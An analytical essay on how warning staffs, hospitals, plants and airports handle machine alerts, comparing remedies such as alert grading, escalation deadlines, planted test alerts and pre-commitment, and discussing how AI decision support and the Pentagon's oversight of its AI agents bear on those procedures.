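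To test these two views against each other, researchers could rate command posts for complexity, tight coupling and reliability habits, then send each post the same mixture of true and false test alerts. They would assign an extra reviewer to some posts at random, because commanders otherwise add reviewers where things have already gone wrong. If Perrow and Sagan are right, the extra reviewer should cause new failures in complex, tightly coupled posts even when their crews have good habits. If the Berkeley group is right, complex, tightly coupled posts with good habits should lose fewer alerts than similar posts with worse habits, even under time pressure.

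Waiting for real accidents would take too long. Ten posts that each fail once a century on average have a 37% chance of going a decade without a failure, and halving the risk raises that chance only to 61%.

### AI inside the organisation

Researchers studying AI and decisions to use force have recently asked how these organisations will change when software does part of the assessing. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect existing AI to influence decisions to start a war through decision-support systems and automated defences that could respond to an attack by themselves. They worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent text for considered judgement, defer to it and let the blame fall on it. Their claim that such models always make things up and only sometimes match reality is overstated, since developers also train models to be accurate. But their worry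 about blame applies even to an accurate model, because if a staff attributes the launcher alert to "the system", ten people can forward it without any of them taking responsibility for it.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a researcher on the same project, looks at the institutions around the leader. Heng recommends teaching decision-makers about AI, having people challenge its recommendations, and keeping audit trails. Heng acknowledges that trained staff may become overconfident, and that a team of challengers can be so remote that leaders ignore it or so close that it adopts their views.

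These proposals are reasonable, but neither article measures whether they work. The Israeli army had red teams in September 2023, and they largely agreed with the prevailing belief. An audit trail should help with drift and missing owners, because it shows who opened an alert and who did nothing. It would do little about silence, because it can't record what a junior analyst decided not to write.

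AI could also weaken some of the older mechanisms and strengthen others. Software that reads every office's reports might connect the launchers, the fuel trucks and the cancelled exercise, which was nobody's job before. But software trained on years of harmless outings may label this one routine, and a summary at each level is another point where the 60% could be dropped. The engineers who install the system become another separate office of the kind Turner described. They know when the system's confidence figure is unreliable, but they usually work outside the command chain.

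### Limits of fieldwork and case studies

Ethnographers can watch the uneventful days that inquiries leave out. But the Berkeley group saw only a few ships, in peacetime and with the Navy's permission, and sailors may take more care when researchers are watching. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they can't show that organisations with worse records lacked the same habits.

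Studies of accidents have the opposite problem, because they leave out the days without one. The operation over Iraq had run for more than 1,000 days without a major accident, and nobody counted the mistakes on those days. If an ordinary day had 120 mistakes, the 130 on 14 April explain very little about the accident. Leveson and colleagues' method looks for inadequate control at every level of an organisation, and with hindsight an analyst can probably find it at each one in almost any accident. The resulting list of faults is useful for deciding what to repair, but it can't show which faults mattered most.

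The witnesses in the Black Hawk case also had strong reasons to slant their accounts. The wingman and several AWACS officers faced criminal charges, although only the senior director went to trial, and he was acquitted. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots' explanations changed significantly within a week. An officer who testified that the helicopters were another section's job might have been describing real confusion, making an excuse, or both. Testimony from people not under investigation is more persuasive. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they too had routinely used the wrong identification code inside the zone and nobody had corrected them.

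## Review procedures that keep alerts actionable

Like military warning staffs, workers in hospitals, chemical plants and airports receive many machine alerts. Most need no action, but ignoring the wrong one can kill people. These workers often learn whether a decision was right much sooner than a military does, so researchers have been able to test some remedies in these settings. Most remedies proposed for command chains are still only recommendations.

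| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts, graded by importance | Dismissing true alerts | Tested in hospitals |
| Planted test images | Taking silence for safety | In use at airports, tested mostly in laboratories |
| Audits of dismissed alerts | Dismissing true alerts | In use in hospitals, little evidence of effect |
| Named recipient and acknowledgement | Losing true alerts | Studied in hospitals |
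| Deadline with automatic escalation | Losing true alerts | Recommended, with indirect hospital evidence |
| Route around a superior | Dismissing or losing true alerts | Tested in hospitals, with mixed results |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Acting on false alarms | Tested in laboratories, in use for fingerprints |
| Devil's-advocate office | Dismissing true alerts | Tested in small groups, poor record in Israel |
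| Source labels and linked corrections | Acting on false information | Partly in use, effect untested |
| Checks for stale records, compulsory vetting | Acting on false information | Recommended |

### Removing alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about possible harm, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors dismiss, or "override", most of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

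An override rate alone is hard to interpret because many alerts are trivial. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive-care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. At those rates, staff would override 900 of every 1,000 alerts, about 144 of them wrongly. Even if the 100 alerts they accepted were all important, they would have dismissed about 59% of the important alerts.

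The same article describes a trial in which intensive-care doctors saw only the alerts most relevant to their patients. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12–14%, and stays in intensive care were shorter. Doctors apparently paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

Narrow alerts can also get more attention from the start. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that a patient's genes made riskier, and doctors overrode only 37% of them. But they overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and about 4% of the rest. Some doctors may have reasoned that a drug the patient had tolerated was safe. Israeli officers reasoned similarly about SIM cards that had been activated before without an attack following.

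Choosing which alerts to remove is harder than it looks. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors about 35 types of alert and then dropped two, a notice that a drug was powerful and one about multiple prescriptions. The hospital kept the alert that doctors disliked most. It told them that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain hour, which a doctor working late needs to know.

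A hospital can look up which drug combinations are dangerous, but a warning staff has no comparable list of movements that precede an attack. It can still start its review with alerts that would never change a decision, such as routine notices that equipment is working.

Chemical plants set limits on alarms after accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in eleven minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour per operator is acceptable, about twelve is the most that is manageable, and ten or more in ten minutes is a flood. These figures rest mostly on engineers' experience, and hospitals have no agreed equivalent. They are targets for alarm designers, and software that enforced them by hiding any alarms over the limit could hide an important one.

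### Grading the alerts that remain

Graded alerts let staff respond quickly to some alerts without interrupting their work for every one. Wiczorek and Manzey reported in 2014 that people who saw how likely an alarm was to be true handled both alarms and a second task better than people who got a plain alarm. They did best when they could also check the raw data.

Paterno and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2009 when they compared two American hospitals whose software used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately serious alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts into tiers and 10% at the other. The hospitals differ in many ways, so the tiers may not explain the whole gap.

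The strictest grade of alert is nearly impossible to override. In a trial published by Strom and colleagues in 2010, such an alert stopped 57% of orders that combined a blood thinner with a particular antibiotic, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. A military system that forced officers to act on its top-grade alerts could do similar harm whenever the grade was wrong.

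Grades also give people a reason to ignore alerts with the lowest grade, and an enemy would try to keep its preparations at that level. A single grade of "60%" might mean either that the vehicles are probably launchers or that an attack is probably coming, so an alert should give its certainty and urgency separately.

### Planted threats and audits

Airports measure screeners' attention with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that they caught or missed a test image. Supervisors can use the results to estimate how often screeners catch threats, even at an airport where nobody has ever brought a bomb. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

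Test images do not guarantee that screeners will catch banned items. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover testers had got them past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of these tests involved items hidden on the body, so the results do not directly measure how well the test images work. Screeners may also learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library, which raises their scores without helping them detect anything new.

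Planting test alerts would also risk setting off a false alarm, as a test scenario on live computers did at NORAD in 1979. Test alerts would have to go no further than the desk being tested, and staff would have to suspend testing in a crisis. Two tests a week would give about 100 results a year. If a desk handled 80 of them properly, its true rate of proper handling would probably lie between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to identify a bad desk but not to rank individual officers.

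An audit of real alerts can show which kind needs fixing. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 serious alerts that staff at a hospital in Jeddah overrode in four months, about 93 a day, even though these alerts required a comment. Staff were more likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts than to alerts about doses or interactions.

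Auditors should judge a mix of dismissed and forwarded military alerts using only what the officer could see at the time, to limit hindsight bias.

### An owner, a reply and a deadline

Sending an alert to a named person prevents the kind of loss that happened to the Phoenix memo. Kuperman and colleagues tested a version of this in a hospital trial, published in 1999, in which a computer paged the responsible doctor when a laboratory result was dangerous. The median time before a doctor ordered treatment was 1.0 hours, compared with 1.6 hours with the hospital's usual phone calls.

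Acknowledgement alone is less useful. Singh and colleagues studied 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' facility in 2009. Doctors never acknowledged 18% of them. After four weeks, 7.3% of the acknowledged alerts and 9.7% of the unacknowledged ones still lacked proper follow-up, a difference that could be due to chance. An acknowledgement therefore needs to include a decision as well as confirm receipt.

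The odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high when the software alerted two doctors as when it alerted one, perhaps because each expected the other to act. The odds were far lower when the radiologist also spoke to someone. Radiologists may have phoned about the most alarming scans, so the calls may explain only part of the difference.

A recorded reason for closing an alert helps only if someone checks it. At the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding an alert was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27%). Both reasons commit the doctor to later action, so an alert closed with such a promise should reopen at a set time.

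Automatic escalation sends an alert to a more senior person if the owner misses a deadline, so someone senior hears about it even if the owner is asleep, busy or has never opened the message. Kuperman's trial supports fast, direct notification, which is only indirect evidence for escalation. The rule interrupts senior officers' sleep and work. A tired officer can also prevent escalation by closing the alert with a stock phrase, as an FBI analyst closed her task on the Phoenix memo. Deadlines that staff can't meet would make this more common.

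### A route around the superior

Escalation doesn't help when an alert's owner responds promptly but wrongly. In that case, a junior person needs permission to go past the immediate superior. Some hospitals let any nurse summon an emergency team when a patient's vital signs cross set limits, without asking the patient's own doctor. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, researchers introduced such teams at about half of 23 Australian hospitals. Calls there rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the other hospitals, but cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths did not fall significantly more. Later reviews, which relied heavily on before-and-after comparisons, were more favourable. Even with permission, staff in the trial often failed to call the team for patients whose vital signs crossed the limits.

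The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends a channel like the US State Department's dissent channel, which lets staff write to senior leaders without fear of retaliation. In July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Officials said the secretary of state read the message and that some of the steps it urged were already under way. Kabul fell about a month later. A full reply through the channel normally takes weeks, so an overnight version would need a duty officer outside the sender's branch who had to reply within minutes.

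### Deciding before seeing the answer

In experiments, people who give their own answer first follow fewer wrong recommendations. Fingerprint examiners use a similar safeguard because of an error in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An FBI computer search produced a list of possible matches for a print from the scene, and an examiner picked out Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed, but Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had read details into the unclear print after seeing Mayfield's.

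The FBI began requiring fingerprint examiners to record the features they see in the print from the scene before they look at a candidate's print. Examiners can still change their marks later, but the first record shows what they changed. Ulery and colleagues reported in 2015 that examiners who declared a match had nearly always altered their marks after seeing the candidate's print.

An imagery analyst could do the same by describing a picture before reading the software's label. This might take a minute, which is too long for a Patriot crew but not for most overnight alerts. It works only if the analyst can see some of the original evidence. Like the experts who agreed about Mayfield, a second reviewer who consults the same database as the first is not independent.

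### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. In experiments that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with the process. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed provoked better thinking than people playing devil's advocate.

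The devil's-advocate office that Israel's army created after the 1973 war later shrank to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief. In September 2023 its chief wrote in two assessments that Hamas's view of the world had changed and that the group would soon attack, but senior officials ignored both.

How much the office's assessments should have changed minds depends on how often it had predicted attacks before. Suppose an office whose job is to dissent warns of war before nine attacks in ten, but also in six quiet months out of ten. Its warning should raise the odds of an attack by only half. If it warns in just one quiet month out of ten, its warning should raise the odds ninefold. A warning is therefore more informative when it comes from an office that chooses when to dissent than from one that must always dissent.

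The Cipher Brief's article suggests training all analysts to challenge assumptions instead of relying on a few designated contrarians. That would spread the skill but could leave nobody responsible for using it. Leaders could also let the office order one check a month, such as a drone flight or turning on a listening device, though nobody seems to have tested this. Even if leaders ignored the office's essay, they would still get the new information.

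### Labels and corrections that travel

A false claim can stay in use after it has been corrected. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi source was a fabricator. His claims about mobile weapons laboratories still appeared in the October 2002 national estimate on Iraq and in Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations. The presidential commission on Iraq intelligence found that the agency had not recalled the original reports. Analysts could still find them without seeing the notice.

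For a correction to reach every product that repeats a claim, the claim would need an identifier that stays attached when staff copy it into a slide or summary. The identifier would link to the original image, intercept or manifest, and show who last checked the claim and whether a machine wrote its wording. American intelligence rules already require source references in finished reports, but these help little if they are dropped from the next briefing. The main difficulty would be making old systems exchange the identifiers, and a wrong identifier would mislead everyone who relied on it.

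Disconnected systems remain common. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports that Greg Ryckman, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said valuable intelligence sits in systems that don't connect. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" and instructs targeting staffs not to rely on local databases.

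The Pentagon's answer is a shared data platform that its chief digital and AI officer, Stanley, calls a "single source of truth" in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). A correction would have to be made only once, but an error would reach everyone just as fast, and there would be no second database to check it against. The platform should keep old entries and analysts' objections visible. Otherwise, another remark like the one about the Minab school could be lost even more completely than the first.

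### Checking the records before a strike

Software can easily find old records. It could flag any target whose picture nobody has examined for two years, or compare each site with public maps. The map comparison might have identified the Minab school. Some alerts could be false, because public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could add a fake school to protect a base, so a person would still have to check them.

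In June 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (DOW), announced an effort that the Los Angeles Times described as being along these lines, but the official announcement gives little support for that description. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It promises rigorous testing and says commanders will make every decision, but it doesn't mention finding stale records. A system that finds targets faster without checking them would add to the reviewers' work.

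The agents also need monitoring. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. By May, one Pentagon platform alone had deployed more than 60,000 agents, according to Stanley.

Target vetting is still optional under the April doctrine. Under an updated section, commands should set guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. Making vetting compulsory would stop a commander from skipping it under pressure. Since Central Command reportedly vetted its targets and still hit the school, the rule would also have to specify what vetting includes, such as checking a recent image and searching outside the official database.

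This would take less staff time than it may seem. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That is about 342 a day, so spending half an hour on each would take about fifteen people working twelve-hour shifts. The bigger problem is delay when a target is about to move. Exempting such targets is reasonable, but commanders could stretch the exemption until it covered most strikes.

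### Who would run the checks

Most of these procedures depend on someone measuring error rates after a system enters service. At the Pentagon, the Responsible AI Division is responsible for part of that work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the division's task was to speed up the use of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The auditors found problems with its workforce and with the forum where officials discuss such issues.

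According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

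The systems may still be monitored despite these vacancies, because GAO explains that the military services and agencies carry out much of the plan themselves. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in all, so the survey can't give a rate for the whole department.

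GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance a priority without naming an office to provide it. A unit that gets new models this often may be grading its alerts with error rates measured on the previous model.

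### A record for one alert at 2 a.m.

The hypothetical launcher alert from the last section shows how the measures fit together. When the alert arises at 02:00, the software shows the imagery analyst the picture alone before it shows its own label. It also opens a record for the analyst and the missile desk officer to fill in.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original evidence | Link to the 01:52 image and the software's exact output |
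| Certainty and reason | 60% that these are a dozen launchers; cloud hides part of the image |
| Analyst's view before seeing the label | Nine launchers outside, perhaps three more under cloud |
| Comparison with the past year | Eight outings, none with more than four launchers |
| Other sources | Radio intercepts: working, nothing unusual. Logistics: fuel trucks moving. Radar satellite: next pass 02:40 |
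| Owner | Missile desk officer, acknowledged 02:02 |
| Decision due | 02:15 |
| Decision and reason | 02:13: wake the shelter crews, because this is the largest outing in a year; look again at 02:40 |
| What would change the decision | Fuelling at the site, or the launchers' return |
| Disagreement | Analyst wants the deputy commander told now; message sent 02:14 |

The owner of an urgent alert, meaning one that might need action before the morning briefing, has three minutes to acknowledge it and fifteen to decide. If the owner misses either deadline, the software phones the watch chief and sends the record as it stands. If there is still no decision after 25 minutes, it phones the deputy commander. "Wait" counts as a decision only if the owner records who will look again and when. The analyst can message the deputy commander directly at any point, and the deputy must reply.

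The comparison covers a year so that slow growth, like that of the convoys in Gaza, shows up. The entry for other sources has to show whether each one is working. Waking the shelter crews takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so 60% is enough to justify it.

### The same rules on a night with 200 alerts

Two hundred alerts in a ten-hour night is twenty an hour, well above the twelve listed as manageable for one operator in ISA-18.2. If each alert took twelve minutes to record in full, recording them all would take 40 hours, but two officers have only 20 between them. They would start filling in fields without checking the alerts, and the records would show checks that nobody had made.

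Suppose instead that the alerts follow the mix the industrial standard recommends, with about 5% in the top grade, 15% in the middle and 80% at the bottom.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts, full record | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Middle-grade alerts, short record, decision within an hour | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Low-grade alerts, read and logged | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
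| Second look at a random tenth of the low-grade alerts | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Hourly check that the sensors are working | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The total is about eight and a quarter hours. One officer could barely manage it and would have no time for anything else, while two would each be busy for about 40% of the night. The hourly sensor check is included because an alert record can't help when no alert arrives.

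Averages don't show the worst case, though. If eight urgent alerts arrived within five minutes, two officers could settle only two before the deadlines. The software would then phone the watch chief about the other six, and some would go on to the deputy commander. An escalation rule that works on a quiet night would overload senior officers with calls just when they most needed to understand the situation.

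If six of the eight alerts come from one satellite, the software can group them into a single case that shows their number and common source. The officers then have three cases, and only one goes to the watch chief. For the large case, they should first check whether the satellite is faulty, since the failed chip at NORAD in 1980 also produced a burst of false missile warnings. But a real attack that only one satellite could see would look much the same, so a group should never get a lower grade than its most serious alert. Alerts from other sensors should stay separate so that a true report isn't closed along with a group judged to be a fault.

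The low grade is the other weak point, because it might contain the night's only true alert. Rechecking one in ten low-grade alerts would probably miss it. The sample is more useful for testing the grading rule. If 2% of low-grade alerts should have been graded higher, a week of samples would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,600 should have been, auditors would find a mistake about once every hundred nights.

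A headquarters could test the new procedure by replaying alerts from past nights with true alerts planted among the recorded ones. It would count how many of the planted alerts reached the deputy commander in time, with the 60% figure and the note about cloud still attached. If the old procedure delivered 60% of the planted alerts and the new one 80%, the staff would need about 80 planted alerts under each procedure to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
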